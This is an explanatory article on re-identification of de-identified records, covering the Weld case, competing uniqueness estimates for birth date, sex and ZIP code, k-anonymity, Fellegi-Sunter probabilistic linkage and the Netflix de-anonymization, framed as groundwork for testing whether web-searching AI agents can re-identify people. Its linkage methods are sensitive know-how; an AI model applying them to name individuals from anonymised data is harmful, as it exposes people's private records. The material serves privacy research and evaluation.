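# Quasi-identifier linkage as a template for testing whether AI agents can re-identify people from open web data

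## How a record without a name can be traced to a person

Re-identification means attaching the right name to a record after someone has removed it. Hospitals, statistical offices and companies share files about people for research and other uses, usually after deleting names, addresses and telephone numbers. The remaining details can still identify one person, because details such as a birth date or postcode also appear beside names in other files. Statisticians have written about this risk since at least the 1980s. In 2026, several studies examined whether AI systems that search the web can do similar matching with less precise clues in text.

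The best-known demonstration dates from 1997 and concerns the medical records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts.

### The Weld case

The Group Insurance Commission bought health insurance for Massachusetts state employees. It held nearly a hundred fields of data on each medical encounter for about 135,000 employees and family members. It believed the data was anonymous, so it gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. The records had no names, but they included each patient's date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code, the American postcode. This was ordinary practice at the time. Sweeney recalled in *Welcome*, a later address to a workshop on the ethics of re-identification, that a file with those three fields was not considered identifiable if it had no names.

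Latanya Sweeney was a graduate student in computer science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology when she learned of the release, and she doubted that it was safe after doing some mental arithmetic. She explains in *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* that 365 birthdays, two sexes and a lifespan of about 78 years make 365 × 2 × 78 = 56,940 combinations, while the average ZIP code had only about 25,000 residents. Many residents should therefore be the only person in their ZIP code with their combination (she later put the share at 87 percent of the US population). She tested this on Weld, whose birth date and home address in Cambridge were public knowledge. For twenty dollars she bought the city's voter registration list on two diskettes. It held the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters.

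Sweeney (2002) reports in *k-Anonymity* that six people on the list had Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three only Weld lived in his ZIP code. His combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code was also unique in the medical data, so his entry on the list could be matched to a single hospital record, linking his name to the diagnoses, procedures and medications in it.

Birth date alone would not have identified Weld or most of his neighbours. Sweeney (1997), in *Weaving Technology and Policy Together to Maintain Confidentiality*, calculated that it singled out 12 percent of the voters on the Cambridge list. Birth date and five-digit ZIP code together singled out 69 percent.

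### The basic terms

A direct identifier is a detail that is enough by itself to name or contact one person, such as a name, an address or a telephone number. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, uses the phrase "explicit identifier" for information that lets someone contact the person by mail or telephone without knowing anything else.

Birth date, sex and ZIP code do not identify a person individually, but together they form a quasi-identifier. Sweeney informally defines this as a set of data elements that "in combination associates uniquely or almost uniquely to an entity". She credits the term to the statistician Tore Dalenius, who used it in a 1986 article on census records. In *The Role of Quasi-identifiers in k-Anonymity Revisited*, Bettini, Wang and Jajodia (2006) say that Dalenius was perhaps the first to use it and that its meaning later shifted.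 Dalenius also worried about details that narrow a record to a small group, since members of the group might collude. The formal definition in Sweeney's 2002 paper is stricter. It counts a set of columns in a table as a quasi-identifier if, for at least one person in the population, that person's values in those columns fit nobody else. The informal definition suits written text better, because the details in a passage often fit a few people rather than just one.

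A de-identified record is a record about a person from which the holder has removed the direct identifiers. People disagree about how much protection the term implies. NIST's *De-Identifying Government Datasets*, a guide from the US standards institute, defines de-identification as any process of removing the association between identifying data and the person they concern, which suggests that the process has succeeded in breaking that link. Sweeney uses "de-identified" only for the removal of direct identifiers, and keeps "anonymous" for data that nobody can link or manipulate to identify the subject with confidence. The Future of Privacy Forum's *New Study Shows Need for De-identification Best Practices* objects that no expert would call a public file with full birth date, ZIP code and sex de-identified. On that view, the Weld case exposed bad practice and is only weak evidence against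 de-identification done well. Sweeney's usage is more practical for testing because anyone can see from the file whether the names are gone, whereas the strength of the protection is what a test has to measure.

The Cambridge voter list served as the identified register, a file that contains names alongside the quasi-identifier. Record linkage means deciding which records in two files belong to the same person. Statistical offices do it for ordinary purposes such as finding duplicates, but it becomes re-identification when one file has names and the other has had them removed. Sweeney notes that knowing only one person fits a description does not identify that person; somebody still has to link the description to a source that contains the name.

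A record's anonymity set is everyone who fits its known details. Bettini and colleagues trace the idea to the cryptographer David Chaum. Among Cambridge voters, Weld's set shrank from 54,805 to six, then to three, then to one. A larger set protects better, but how large it must be depends on how badly someone wants to identify the person. Sweeney observed in 1997 that a determined person could visit ten candidates, telephone a hundred or send letters to a thousand.

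### Barth-Jones's objection

The anonymity set for Weld's hospital record includes everyone who might have been the patient, whether or not they had registered to vote. This point is central to *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012), a critique by Daniel Barth-Jones, an epidemiologist at Columbia University. He interpolated between the 1990 and 2000 censuses and estimated that Cambridge had about 99,435 residents at the time. The voter list covered 55 percent of them, so an unregistered man in the same ZIP code could have shared Weld's birth date without appearing on the list.

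Barth-Jones calls the underlying mistake "the myth of the perfect population register". A person missing from the register is protected directly, because no one can find him on it, and he also makes a match less certain for anyone who shares his details. If one such person is missing, a match that looks certain has at most a 50% chance of being correct. Bettini and colleagues describe the same error from the matcher's side, noting that someone who knows only part of a population will believe the anonymity set is smaller than it is. Sweeney herself warned in 1997 that local census data are usually inaccurate in college towns, and Cambridge is home to Harvard and MIT.

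The 2000 census counted 174 men aged fifty in Weld's ZIP code. If birthdays fall evenly over the year, the chance that none of the other 173 shared his birthday is (364/365)^173, or about 62 percent. With 150 men, the lowest number Barth-Jones thought plausible, the chance rises to 66 percent. He concluded that the voter list alone gave at best a two-in-three chance that the match was right.

That estimate is probably too low. It counts every man of fifty in the ZIP code as a possible double, even though the voter list had already ruled out the registered ones. By Barth-Jones's own figures, about 35 percent of Cambridge adults were not on the list. At that rate, about 61 of the 173 men would be unregistered, which puts the chance of no double at about 85 percent. In a city full of students, men of fifty may well have registered at a higher rate than the average adult, which would raise the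 chance further. The objection still holds in principle, because 85 percent is not certainty.

Barth-Jones also calls the voter list "superfluous" to the match, because Weld's hospital stay was already public knowledge. On 18 May 1996 Weld collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony at Bentley College. Local television showed the footage repeatedly, and newspapers reported which hospital had admitted him, that he had undergone a stress test and other procedures, and that he had gone home the next day with a diagnosis of influenza. Anyone holding the insurance data could have looked for a record with that hospital, those dates and that diagnosis.

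He is right about that, and the reason matters for any later test. As governor, Weld was almost sure to be in a file of state employees, and only one record in it had his combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code. If a person is certainly in the file and only one record fits, that record is theirs, provided the fields are correct, no matter how many unregistered people in the ZIP code share their sex and birth date. Sweeney could reason this way because she started with a famous name and looked for his record. Someone who starts with an unknown patient's record and wants a name needs the register, and every gap in it weakens the result.

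An ordinary resident was much less likely to be identified than the story suggests. Barth-Jones estimated that about 45,000 of the 88,000 adults in Cambridge were probably unique on the three fields, but that about 16,000 of them were not on the voter list. This left roughly 29,000 people, 29 percent of the city, whom the method could have identified, and only if they also appeared in the hospital data. He does not find this figure reassuring, and accepts that simple combinations of detailed fields can put an unacceptable share of a population at risk and that stripping names and addresses from a file is not enough.

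American regulators also chose to make these fields less precise. A standard in the federal health privacy rule that took effect in 2003 allows data holders to publish only the year of birth and, usually, the first three digits of the ZIP code. Barth-Jones calculated that with those fields, the search that identified Weld would have matched about 7,300 men.

### From files to agents

The method works without birth dates. Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* quotes Sweeney as saying that any unique combination found in both a de-identified and an identified dataset can be used to link them. One of her 1997 examples is a children's hospital with a single patient over forty-five. A released file might give only that patient's age and city, which thousands of people share, but the staff would remember such an unusual patient and could supply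 the missing details.

Interviews and forum posts are full of details of this sort, such as an unusual career change, a narrow research topic or a conference in a particular year. Many of these details also appear on web pages next to a name. The work of connecting them long protected people from being identified. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) argues that successful linkage used to require subject expertise, custom algorithms and extensive manual corroboration, and it examines whether AI agents weaken that barrier.

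An agent here is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. The model is a program trained on very large amounts of text, and it can read, summarise and reason about text. Developers give it web search by connecting it to software that runs its queries and returns the results as text. The model reads them, opens a page that looks useful or tries a different query, and continues until it has an answer or stops without one. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, reports that widely available agents can search the web, cross-reference details and propose likely matches after a few instructions in plain language. A model can also draw on its memory, meaning what it learned in training, so a correct name doesn't prove that the search found it. *AgentDoxx* (2026) lists the added effect of web search among the things that earlier studies had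 not measured systematically.

Sweeney's test has a release, a register, a join and a check. In the Weld case, the release was the insurance data, the register was the voter list, and the join was an exact match on three fields. News reports of the governor's illness could serve as the check, because they could confirm the match without relying on those fields. Applying the test to an agent that searches the web requires identifying what plays each of these parts.

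The register is the hardest part to replace. In her 2002 paper, Sweeney assumes that a data holder can tell which fields of a file also appear in outside sources, and so knows which to protect. With a voter list, the data holder can check the column headings. Nobody can list the matching fields for the whole web, because almost any remark in an interview might match something on some page. The web also has no census. Barth-Jones could use one to work out that 45 percent of Cambridge was missing from the voter list and estimate how this affected the match. An agent that finds one scientist who fits an interview has no comparable figure for the scientists who would fit just as well but have left little trace online.

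## How many people share a birth date, sex and postcode

Birth date, sex and ZIP code single out 87 percent of Americans by one estimate and about 63 percent by another. Sweeney published the higher figure in 2000, using the 1990 census. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise with the 2000 census and got the lower one. Both had to estimate from coarser counts because the Census Bureau, to protect privacy, does not publish how many people in a ZIP code were born on each day.

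### Sweeney's count

Sweeney used census totals to split the residents of each of 29,343 ZIP codes into eight age bands: under 12, 12 to 18, 19 to 24, four ten-year bands up to 64, and 65 and over. She then worked out how many combinations of sex and birth date were possible in each band. The band from 25 to 34 covers ten years, so it has 2 × 365 × 10 = 7,300 combinations. The band from 19 to 24 covers six years and has 4,380. She allowed twelve years for the oldest band, which gives 8,760.

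She then counted everyone in a ZIP code's band as likely to be unique if the band held no more people than there were combinations, and nobody if it held more. (In her printed formula, the groups labelled "uniquely identified" are the ones subtracted, but her text makes the rule clear.) Adding up the bands across the country gave 216 million people out of 248 million, or 87.1 percent.

The same method with counties in place of ZIP codes gave 18.1 percent. For towns, her abstract gives 53 percent, or 132 million people, and later authors usually repeat that figure. But the band totals in her tables add up to 145 million, or 58.4 percent.

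By ZIP code, the share of people counted as unique was lowest for ages 19 to 34, at 75 percent, and highest for ages 55 to 64, at 99 percent. In about 95 percent of ZIP codes, no age band had more residents than possible combinations of birth date and sex, so Sweeney counted every resident as unique. The ZIP code of the state university at Stony Brook, New York, was an exception despite having only 5,418 residents. It had 4,666 residents aged 19 to 24 but only 4,380 possible combinations for that band, so she counted none of them as unique and put the ZIP code at 13 percent, though the same rule would have given 100 percent if the band had 300 fewer residents.

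### Golle's count

Golle used a more detailed table, which gave the number of males and females at each single year of age, up to 99, in 33,233 ZIP code areas. He assumed that births fall evenly over the 365 days of the year, which is close to the truth, and used probability to estimate how many people share their birth date, sex and ZIP code area with no one else.

Suppose n people in a ZIP code have the same sex and year of birth, and there are N possible birthdays. One of them is alone on her birthday if each of the other n − 1 people was born on one of the other N − 1 days. The chance of that is ((N − 1)/N)^(n − 1). Adding up this chance for all n people gives the expected number who are alone:

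n × ((N − 1)/N)^(n − 1)

If birthdays are spread evenly through the year, then among 100 women born in the same year and living in the same ZIP code, about 76 will share a birthday with none of the others (100 × (364/365)^99). Golle made this calculation for each sex and age in every ZIP code and found that birth date, sex and ZIP code were unique for 63.3 percent of the population in the 2000 census. He got 61 percent for 1990, the census Sweeney used, so population changes between the two censuses do not explain why her figure was 87 percent.

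The table sets the results side by side, as percentages of the US population whom the details single out when sex is also known.

| Details known besides sex | Sweeney's rule, 1990 census | Golle's formula, 2000 census |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ZIP code, full birth date | 87.1 | 63.3 |
| ZIP code, month and year of birth | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| ZIP code, year of birth | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| County, full birth date | 18.1 | 14.8 |
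| County, month and year of birth | 0.04 | 0.2 |

### Why the two counts differ

Suppose one ZIP code has 365 men born in 1960. Sweeney's rule compares the 365 men with 365 possible birthdays and counts every man as unique, which would be true only if no two shared a birthday. Golle's formula gives 365 × (364/365)^364, or about 134 unique men (37 percent). By the same reasoning, about 134 days would be nobody's birthday, and the other 231 men would share the remaining 97 days.

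Sweeney justified her rule by the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least one hole must contain more than one pigeon. This proves that some people share a birth date when people outnumber dates, but not that everyone does. It also does not prove that people have unique birth dates when dates outnumber people, since 365 men could all have been born on the same day.

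The rule can therefore overcount or undercount unique people. If a band has half as many people as combinations, the rule counts all of them as unique, but only about 61 percent would be if they were spread evenly at random. If it has twice as many people as combinations, the rule counts nobody as unique, though about 14 percent would be. For full birth dates within ZIP codes, the rule counts too many people because most are in bands below the limit. The largest ZIP code in which Sweeney counted everyone as unique had 48,549 residents, and about 42 percent of them would be unique if their ages were evenly spread.

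With only the month and year of birth, the 25 to 34 age band has 240 combinations. Most people are in bands whose population is well over that limit, so the rule counts too few people as unique. This is consistent with the table, where Sweeney's figures are higher than Golle's for full birth dates and lower for less precise ones.

Neither paper gives this explanation; it comes from comparing the two methods. Golle wrote that he lacked the details of Sweeney's data and analysis, and he suspected that the data explained the gap. He noted that the complete 1990 count could not be searched by ZIP code, while a smaller sample file could be searched that way but grouped ages in five-year intervals. Sweeney's reference list cites the sample file, so he was probably right that she used it. But the coarse ages are unlikely to account for most of the gap. Golle's formula also works on a ten-year band,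 and it would count 37 percent of the people in a full band as unique, while Sweeney's rule counts all of them.

The nearest published version of the explanation seems to be an exchange under Cook's blog post *Simulating identification by zip code, sex, and birthdate*. To show that 87 percent was plausible, Cook simulated assigning 9,330 people, the average population of a ZIP code area, at random to 56,940 combinations of sex and birth date. In ten runs, between 84.3 and 85.7 percent of people had a unique combination. A reader commented that Sweeney seemed to have used a hard threshold, and asked whether a simulation like Cook's would give a better estimate. Someone agreed in a reply that "it's really a probability problem".

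Cook's result came close to Sweeney's largely by coincidence. He simulated a ZIP code of average population, but the average American lives in a much larger one, because more people live in large ZIP codes. The means and standard deviations in Sweeney's tables imply that the average resident had about 26,000 people in their ZIP code. Cook also gives a shortcut in which the share of people whose birth date and sex are unique in their ZIP code is roughly e^(−people/combinations). With 26,000 people and 56,940 combinations, this gives 63 percent, which is closer to Golle's result than such a rough method would be expected to get.

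Papers have continued to cite the 87 percent figure since Golle's correction. *An Abstract View on the De-anonymization Process* (2019) attributes it to the pigeonhole principle without comment. Patterson (2023), in *Analysis of Risks to Data Privacy Throughout European Countries*, writes that it "has held up over time" and uses similar reasoning to compare 51 European countries. Patterson also takes it to mean that 87 percent of the pigeonholes contain at most one person, which is different from the share of people who are unique. In the example of the 365 men, about 74 percent of days have at most one man, but only 37 percent of the men have a day to themselves. *Routes for breaching and protecting genetic privacy* (2013) is more careful and gives "more than 60%" of the population, which is the safer figure to quote.

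### What uneven ages do to the estimate

The Cambridge voter list offers a check on such estimates, because Sweeney had the actual birth dates. In her 2000 paper, she counts five ZIP codes, two sexes and 365 birthdays in each of a hundred years, or 365,000 combinations for 54,805 voters. If every combination were equally likely, about 86 percent of the voters would be unique.

In her 1997 counts, 12 percent of voters were unique by birth date alone and 69 percent by birth date and ZIP code, whereas an even spread would predict 22 and 74 percent. The estimate of 86 percent for all three fields is therefore probably too high as well. Voters are not spread evenly over a hundred birth years, since none are children and few are very old, and the five ZIP codes are unlikely to have equal numbers of voters.

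Barth-Jones used Golle's method to estimate that 51 percent of adults in Cambridge had a unique combination of birth date, sex and ZIP code. If the same 88,000 people were spread evenly over the 365,000 combinations, about 79 percent would be unique. His estimate is lower because it accounted for how many people of each age and sex lived in each ZIP code, and Cambridge has many students of about the same age. Golle found the same effect nationally, where the number of people sharing a combination peaked sharply around age 20, mostly in university towns.

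Golle's formula extends to uneven values. If a proportion p₁ of people have the first combination, p₂ the second and so on, the expected number of people who are alone is

n × [p₁(1 − p₁)^(n − 1) + p₂(1 − p₂)^(n − 1) + …]

This reduces to the earlier formula when every combination is equally common. When some are much more common than others, people with common combinations are likely to share them, while people with rare ones are easier to re-identify than average. For example, a ninety-year-old man in a student district probably shares his combination with few people, if any.

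Assuming that people are spread evenly across birth dates and postcodes can overstate how many are unique, as Dutch population registers show. *A study on the re-identifiability of Dutch citizens* (2010) counted unique combinations directly in official records for 2.7 million people, about 16 percent of the population. Birth date and the four-digit part of the postcode were together unique for 67.0 percent of them. Patterson's figures for the Netherlands are 17.1 million people, 5,314 postal codes and a life expectancy of 81.9 years. If those postal codes are the four-digit ones, an even spread would make about 90 percent of people unique. Part of the difference may come from the sample, which covered only some municipalities.

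In the same Dutch records, birth date, sex and full postcode, which covers a much smaller area, singled out 99.4 percent of people. In the United States, even sex and age in years can be enough if the area is small. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) reports that 44 percent of the population is unique on sex and age within their census block, the smallest area for which the bureau publishes counts. In blocks with fewer than ten residents, the figure is over 95 percent. Golle found that 0.2 percent of people were unique on sex and year of birth within their ZIP code.

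### The best score that guessing can reach

The unique share is the proportion of people a matcher can name with certainty from a complete and correct list. A matcher that has to name somebody for every record will name a larger share correctly, because some of its guesses will be right.

Suppose two Cambridge voters have the same birth date, sex and ZIP code, and a file contains one record for each of them. The three fields do not show which record belongs to which voter. A matcher that gives the first voter's name for both records will get one right. A matcher that assigns the two names at random, one to each record, will get both right half the time and neither right the other half, so it also averages one. Without further information, the best average a matcher can achieve is one correct name per group, whatever the group's size.

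The expected number of correct names can therefore be no higher than the number of different combinations that occur in the list. Dividing by the number of people gives the guessing ceiling, the best share of correct names that anyone can expect from these fields alone:

guessing ceiling = distinct combinations ÷ people

If the file covers only a random sample of the voters, the expected ceiling is the same. A record whose combination fits k voters has a 1 in k chance of receiving the right name. Averaged over all voters, that chance is again the number of distinct combinations divided by the number of voters.

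For Cambridge, an even spread of 54,805 voters would fill about 50,900 of the 365,000 combinations, so the ceiling on correct matches is about 93 percent. Unique voters account for 86 points of that, and the other seven come from correct guesses among the rest. The gap between the ceiling and the unique share is much wider in a crowded group. The 365 men born in 1960 would occupy about 231 birthdays, so a matcher using only their birthdays could correctly name 63 percent of them on average, although only 37 percent are unique.

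Anyone who has the actual list can find its ceiling without making assumptions about birthdays, by counting the distinct combinations of values in the relevant columns. If an AI agent receives only these three fields and the voter list, yet correctly names well over 93 percent of a large sample, it must have used something else, such as a detail left in the record by mistake or its memory of a particular person. In a small sample, it could also exceed the ceiling by luck.

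The calculation assumes that the list is complete, that the fields are correct and that every member of a group is equally likely to be the answer. The last assumption often fails outside a test. If two men fit a record of treatment for a sports injury and one is a professional footballer, guessing the footballer has a better than even chance of being right. The extra accuracy comes from the occupation and the injury, so the ceiling has to be recalculated with those details included.

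### k-anonymity

Data holders can require these groups to have a minimum size. A table is k-anonymous for a given set of quasi-identifier columns if every combination of values found in those columns appears in at least k rows. In a 5-anonymous hospital table with columns for birth year, sex and ZIP code, each row has the same three values as at least four others. *Lowering the cost of anonymization* describes this as hiding everyone in a crowd. It says the first step is to list the columns an attacker is assumed to know, and the guarantee covers only those columns.

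Under k-anonymity, every combination of values in the listed columns appears in at least k rows, so a table of n rows has at most n/k different combinations. Someone who uses only those columns can therefore expect to name at most one person in k correctly, or 20 percent when k is 5.

Golle applies the term to people in a population, where a person is k-anonymous if k people, including that person, share the same details. This number can be very different from the one for a row in a table. If a hospital file contained only one 50-year-old man from Weld's ZIP code, his row would be 1-anonymous, but the man himself would be 174-anonymous, because the census counted 174 men of his age there. An attacker who knew that a particular man of that age and ZIP code was in the file could pick out his record, but an attacker who started from the record would have 174 candidates.

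Golle's figures show that people who are not unique may still share their details with only a few others. County, sex and full birth date single out only 14.8 percent of the population, but 43.6 percent are in groups of five or fewer. Among people over 60, 63 percent are in groups that small. Groups are much larger when only the year of birth is known. With ZIP code, sex and year of birth, the median person under 50 belongs to a group of about 200, and nine in ten belong to a group of at least 40. Golle recommends that people who are willing to give false details on a form claim to be a 21-year-old man from Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, where 4,099 other men would fit the description.

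### Estimating uniqueness when no census has the answer

Golle could use a census table that counts people by age, sex and place together. Medical and commercial files have many more fields, and usually nobody has counted the whole population by all of them at once. Researchers have therefore built statistical models to estimate how many people have a unique combination of values.

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Re-Identifiability*, Koot (2013) models groups of people who disclose details such as birth date, age, height and weight. Koot measures how unevenly the values are spread by their Kullback-Leibler distance from an even spread. If there are N possible values and a proportion pᵢ of people have value i, this distance is the sum of pᵢ × ln(N × pᵢ) over all the values. It is zero when every value is equally common and grows as more people share a few values. Estimates using this distance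 were accurate on example sets of real data. Koot also accounts for correlated fields. Tall people are usually heavier, so someone who knows a person's height learns less from their weight than the number of possible weights would suggest.

Rocher and colleagues proposed a more general model in 2019. Slashdot's *You're Very Easy To Track Down* describes it as a machine-learning model, built by researchers at Imperial College London and the University of Louvain, that estimates how easily someone could re-identify a given person in an anonymised data set. People could enter their ZIP code, sex and birth date on a website to see their score. The model estimates from a sample how common each value is in each field, then uses a Gaussian copula, a statistical tool for describing how fields vary together, to estimate how rare a full combination would be in the whole population.

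A model of the whole population partly answers Barth-Jones's objection about incomplete registers, because it estimates the chance that somebody outside the sample has the same details. It does not show whether any file with names contains those details, so a high score on the website means only that a person's combination of details is rare.

The estimate also depends on having a sample with the right columns. Such samples are easy to find for birth date, sex and ZIP code, but if an interview mentions a career change and a conference talk, there is usually no table that could be used to estimate how many people share both.

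## Joining two files when fields are wrong, missing or shared

The calculations so far assume that the fields are correct and the list is complete. Real files contain typing errors, old addresses and blanks, and some people appear in one file but not the other. Anyone joining two such files has to decide how much disagreement to tolerate. A looser rule produces more correct matches but also more wrong ones.

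### Where an exact join fails

An exact join links two records only if they agree on every chosen field. *Probabilistic record linkage* (Sayers, Ben-Shlomo and colleagues, 2015) describes an exact join on first and last names between two files that listed the same four people. The join matched only one of the four and missed the others because of differences such as a missing hyphen, a shortened first name and "Steel" for "Steele".

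Errors like these affect a small share of any one field, but they add up in a large file. In *ADGN*, Ansolabehere and Hersh (2017) examined a list of 7.9 million Texas voters, of whom 19,172 had no residential ZIP code and 16,208 had no street number. Another 5,196 had a birth date of 1 January 1900, which a clerk probably entered when the real date was unknown. Such a placeholder can do more harm than a blank because it makes strangers appear to share a birth date.

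Exact rules miss many true matches but seldom link the wrong people if they use enough fields. *Challenges in administrative data linkage for research* makes this point about British hospital admissions, which a three-step rule links by health service number, birth date, sex and postcode. One way to miss fewer matches is to accept several combinations of fields. For the court case, Ansolabehere and Hersh counted two records as a match if they agreed on any three of address, birth date, gender and name, so that one bad field could not prevent a match. They checked the rule on records that also held a Social Security number, and it found 98 percent of the matches made with that number.

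Fields can also disagree without anyone having made a mistake, since people move house and change their names. *How Fast Stored Household Assignments Go Stale* (Chaudhary, 2026) followed North Carolina voters from 2008 to 2026 by their permanent voter numbers. Among people still registered in 2024, 83 percent had a current address that was already in the 2016 file. But the file still showed exactly the right household at that address for only 32 percent of those people. A clue about who someone lives with can therefore be out of date even if that person has never moved.

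### People missing from the register

A join cannot identify anyone who is missing from the register. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom a matcher names correctly. If everyone in the de-identified file counts as identifiable, recall cannot exceed the register's coverage, which was 55 percent for the Cambridge voter list.

Coverage is often far from complete. Barth-Jones cites an estimate that 29 percent of Americans of voting age are not registered to vote. Chaudhary cites a Pew Research Center study that looked for members of a national survey panel in five commercial voter files. The study found 50 to 79 percent of them, depending on the file, and found only 14 percent of those who had moved in the past year in all five.

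Gaps in the register also lead to misidentification, because an unregistered patient's neighbour can look like the only match. Estimating how often this happens requires knowing how often different people's records agree by chance and how often records of the same person disagree.

### Weighing each field

Howard Newcombe and colleagues used both kinds of information in 1959 to link Canadian birth and marriage records by computer. *(Almost) all of entity resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2022) reports that the program found about 98.3 percent of the true matches, and that about 0.7 percent of its links were wrong. It processed ten records a minute. Ten years later, *Theory for Record Linkage* (Fellegi and Sunter, 1969) turned the approach into a general theory that linkage software still uses.

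Their method compares two records field by field and needs two probabilities for each field. The m probability is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, and it falls below 1 because of errors and changes. The u probability is the chance that the field agrees when the records belong to different people, and it depends on how common the values are.

A matcher can estimate u by counting values in the files. Estimating m is harder, because nobody knows at the start which pairs are true matches. One way is to start with pairs that almost certainly match, as in a study described by Sayers and colleagues that used hospital records sharing a patient number. If year of birth agrees in 95 percent of such pairs, its m is 0.95. Fellegi and Sunter also showed how to estimate both probabilities without any known matches, from how often different combinations of fields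 agree across the two files.

Agreement on a field makes a true match more likely by a factor of m/u. Disagreement changes the odds by a factor of (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally less than 1. If the fields are independent, the factors for all of them can be multiplied together. It is easier to add logarithms, so each field receives a weight:

weight if the field agrees = log₂(m/u)

weight if it disagrees = log₂((1 − m)/(1 − u))

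With base-2 logarithms, each extra point of weight doubles the odds that two records match. A blank field has a weight of zero because it provides no evidence.

The weight can also depend on the value. In an example from Sayers and colleagues, two files each contain seven people called Smith and three called Sayers. Agreement on "Smith" multiplies the odds of a match by about 1.7, and agreement on "Sayers" by 5. Near-agreement can receive a weight between those for full agreement and disagreement. For example, "Steele" and "Steel" differ by one letter in six, which makes them 83 percent similar.

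The matcher adds up the weights and compares the total with two thresholds. Pairs above the upper threshold are links and pairs below the lower one are non-links. Those in between are "possible links", which a person has to check.

To set the thresholds, Fellegi and Sunter rank every possible pattern of agreement and disagreement by its total weight. They accept patterns as links from the top down until the share of false pairs accepted reaches a chosen limit, and reject patterns from the bottom up until the share of true pairs rejected reaches another. The patterns left in the middle go to review. Fellegi and Sunter proved that no other rule with the same two limits sends fewer pairs to review. Binette and Steorts report, however, that staff matching the 1990 US census chose their thresholds by "eyeballing" lists of pairs.

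Comparing every record in one file with every record in the other is slow, since two files of 100,000 records make ten billion pairs. Matchers usually divide the files into blocks, for example by postcode, and compare records only within a block. This saves time but misses matches for people whose postcode is wrong or out of date in one of the files.

### A worked example

Suppose a hospital record gives a patient's birth date, sex and postcode, and a complete register lists a million people, including the patient. The register covers 30 postcodes and 27,740 possible birth dates (76 years of 365 days). The table shows assumed probabilities and the resulting weights.

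| Field | m | u | Factor if it agrees | Weight if it agrees | Weight if it disagrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birth date | 0.97 | 1/27,740 | 26,908 | 14.7 | −5.1 |
| Sex | 0.99 | 1/2 | 1.98 | 1.0 | −5.6 |
| Postcode | 0.90 | 1/30 | 27 | 4.8 | −3.3 |

Before any comparison, the odds that a particular person on the register is the patient are about 1 to 1 million. If all three fields agree, the odds rise by a factor of 26,908 × 1.98 × 27, or about 1.44 million, to about 1.4 to 1, a probability of 59 percent. If the birth date and sex agree but the postcode does not, the probability is about 1 in 180.

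Counting the expected matches gives the same answer. The probability that the patient's own entry agrees on all three fields is 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.90, or 0.864. Among the other 999,999 people, an average of 0.60 will agree on all three by chance. The right person therefore accounts for 0.864 of the 1.465 expected full matches, or 59 percent.

That figure applies to someone who has compared only one pair. If a search of the rest of the register finds nobody else who agrees on all three fields, the match can be wrong only if the patient's own entry disagrees on at least one field (probability 0.136) and exactly one stranger agrees on all three. With an average of 0.60 chance matches, having exactly one is 0.60 times as likely as having none. The odds that the sole match is right are therefore 0.864 to 0.136 × 0.60, or nearly 11 to 1, which raises the probability to 91 percent. If the search finds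 a second full match, each of the two has about a 48 percent probability of being right.

The basic Fellegi-Sunter method leaves this information out because it treats every pair separately. Binette and Steorts point out that it can also produce impossible results, such as linking two different marriages to the same birth. Some later methods estimate all the links together to avoid this.

The 91 percent depends on the register being complete. If it instead contains a random 55 percent of the same million people, the probability that the patient's entry is present and fully agrees drops to 0.475, and the average number of chance matches falls to 0.33. By the same reasoning, a sole match is then right 73 percent of the time. Out of 1,000 patients, the complete register would produce 474 correct sole matches and 45 wrong ones, while the incomplete register would produce 342 correct and 125 wrong.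 The gaps reduce recall, but they also nearly triple the number of people the matcher misidentifies.

All these figures assume that the fields are independent and their values evenly spread. Uneven ages, like those in Cambridge, would make chance matches more common. Fellegi and Sunter believed that their method would tolerate some dependence if the files held enough identifying information. Binette and Steorts report that actual error rates have often differed from the method's predictions, so later researchers corrected the thresholds using pairs of records already known to match or not to match.

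### From three fields to thousands

Almost everyone has a birth date, a sex and a postcode. A history of film ratings is sparse, meaning that it has thousands of possible fields, one for each film, and nearly all of them are blank for any one person. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, removed the names from 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and released the ratings for a contest to improve its recommendations.

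In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) examined how much someone would need to know about a subscriber to find that person's record. An acquaintance might know about any handful of films, so no fixed set of columns could serve as the quasi-identifier. Their algorithm scores every record in the file by comparing it with the known films.

Films that few subscribers rated add more to the score than popular ones. Each film's weight is one divided by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film with 100 ratings counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000. This weighting is a rule of thumb, and if m is close to 1, the Fellegi-Sunter formula would make the film with 100 ratings count more than five times as much as the popular one.

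Near-matches also count, but a film adds less to the score the further its recorded rating or date is from the known one. No single disagreement rules a record out, so the method can still work when a few details are completely wrong.

The algorithm reports a match only if the highest score is well above the second highest. It divides the gap between the two by the standard deviation of all the scores, and the result must be more than 1.5. This test serves the same purpose as searching the register for a second match in the hospital example.

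Narayanan and Shmatikov tested the algorithm by taking a few ratings from a record, adding errors and trying to find the record again. With eight ratings, of which two could be wrong, and dates up to 14 days out, they could pick out 99 percent of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68 percent. For the other 32 percent, about 3 bits of uncertainty remained, the same as choosing among eight equally likely candidates. Dates helped a great deal, but six correct ratings out of eight still picked out 84 percent of subscribers without them if the films were outside the 500 most rated.

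Netflix had released records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so if the target's was missing, a wrong record could have looked like the only match, as with an incomplete voter list. To check for this, the researchers deleted the target's record and ran the search again. With enough known ratings, the algorithm usually reported no match, because most subscribers had nobody else in the file with even a moderately similar set of films. Three demographic fields leave a much smaller margin against a false match. In the hospital example their combined weight was 20.5, and almost 20 points of that were needed to overcome the starting odds of one in a million.

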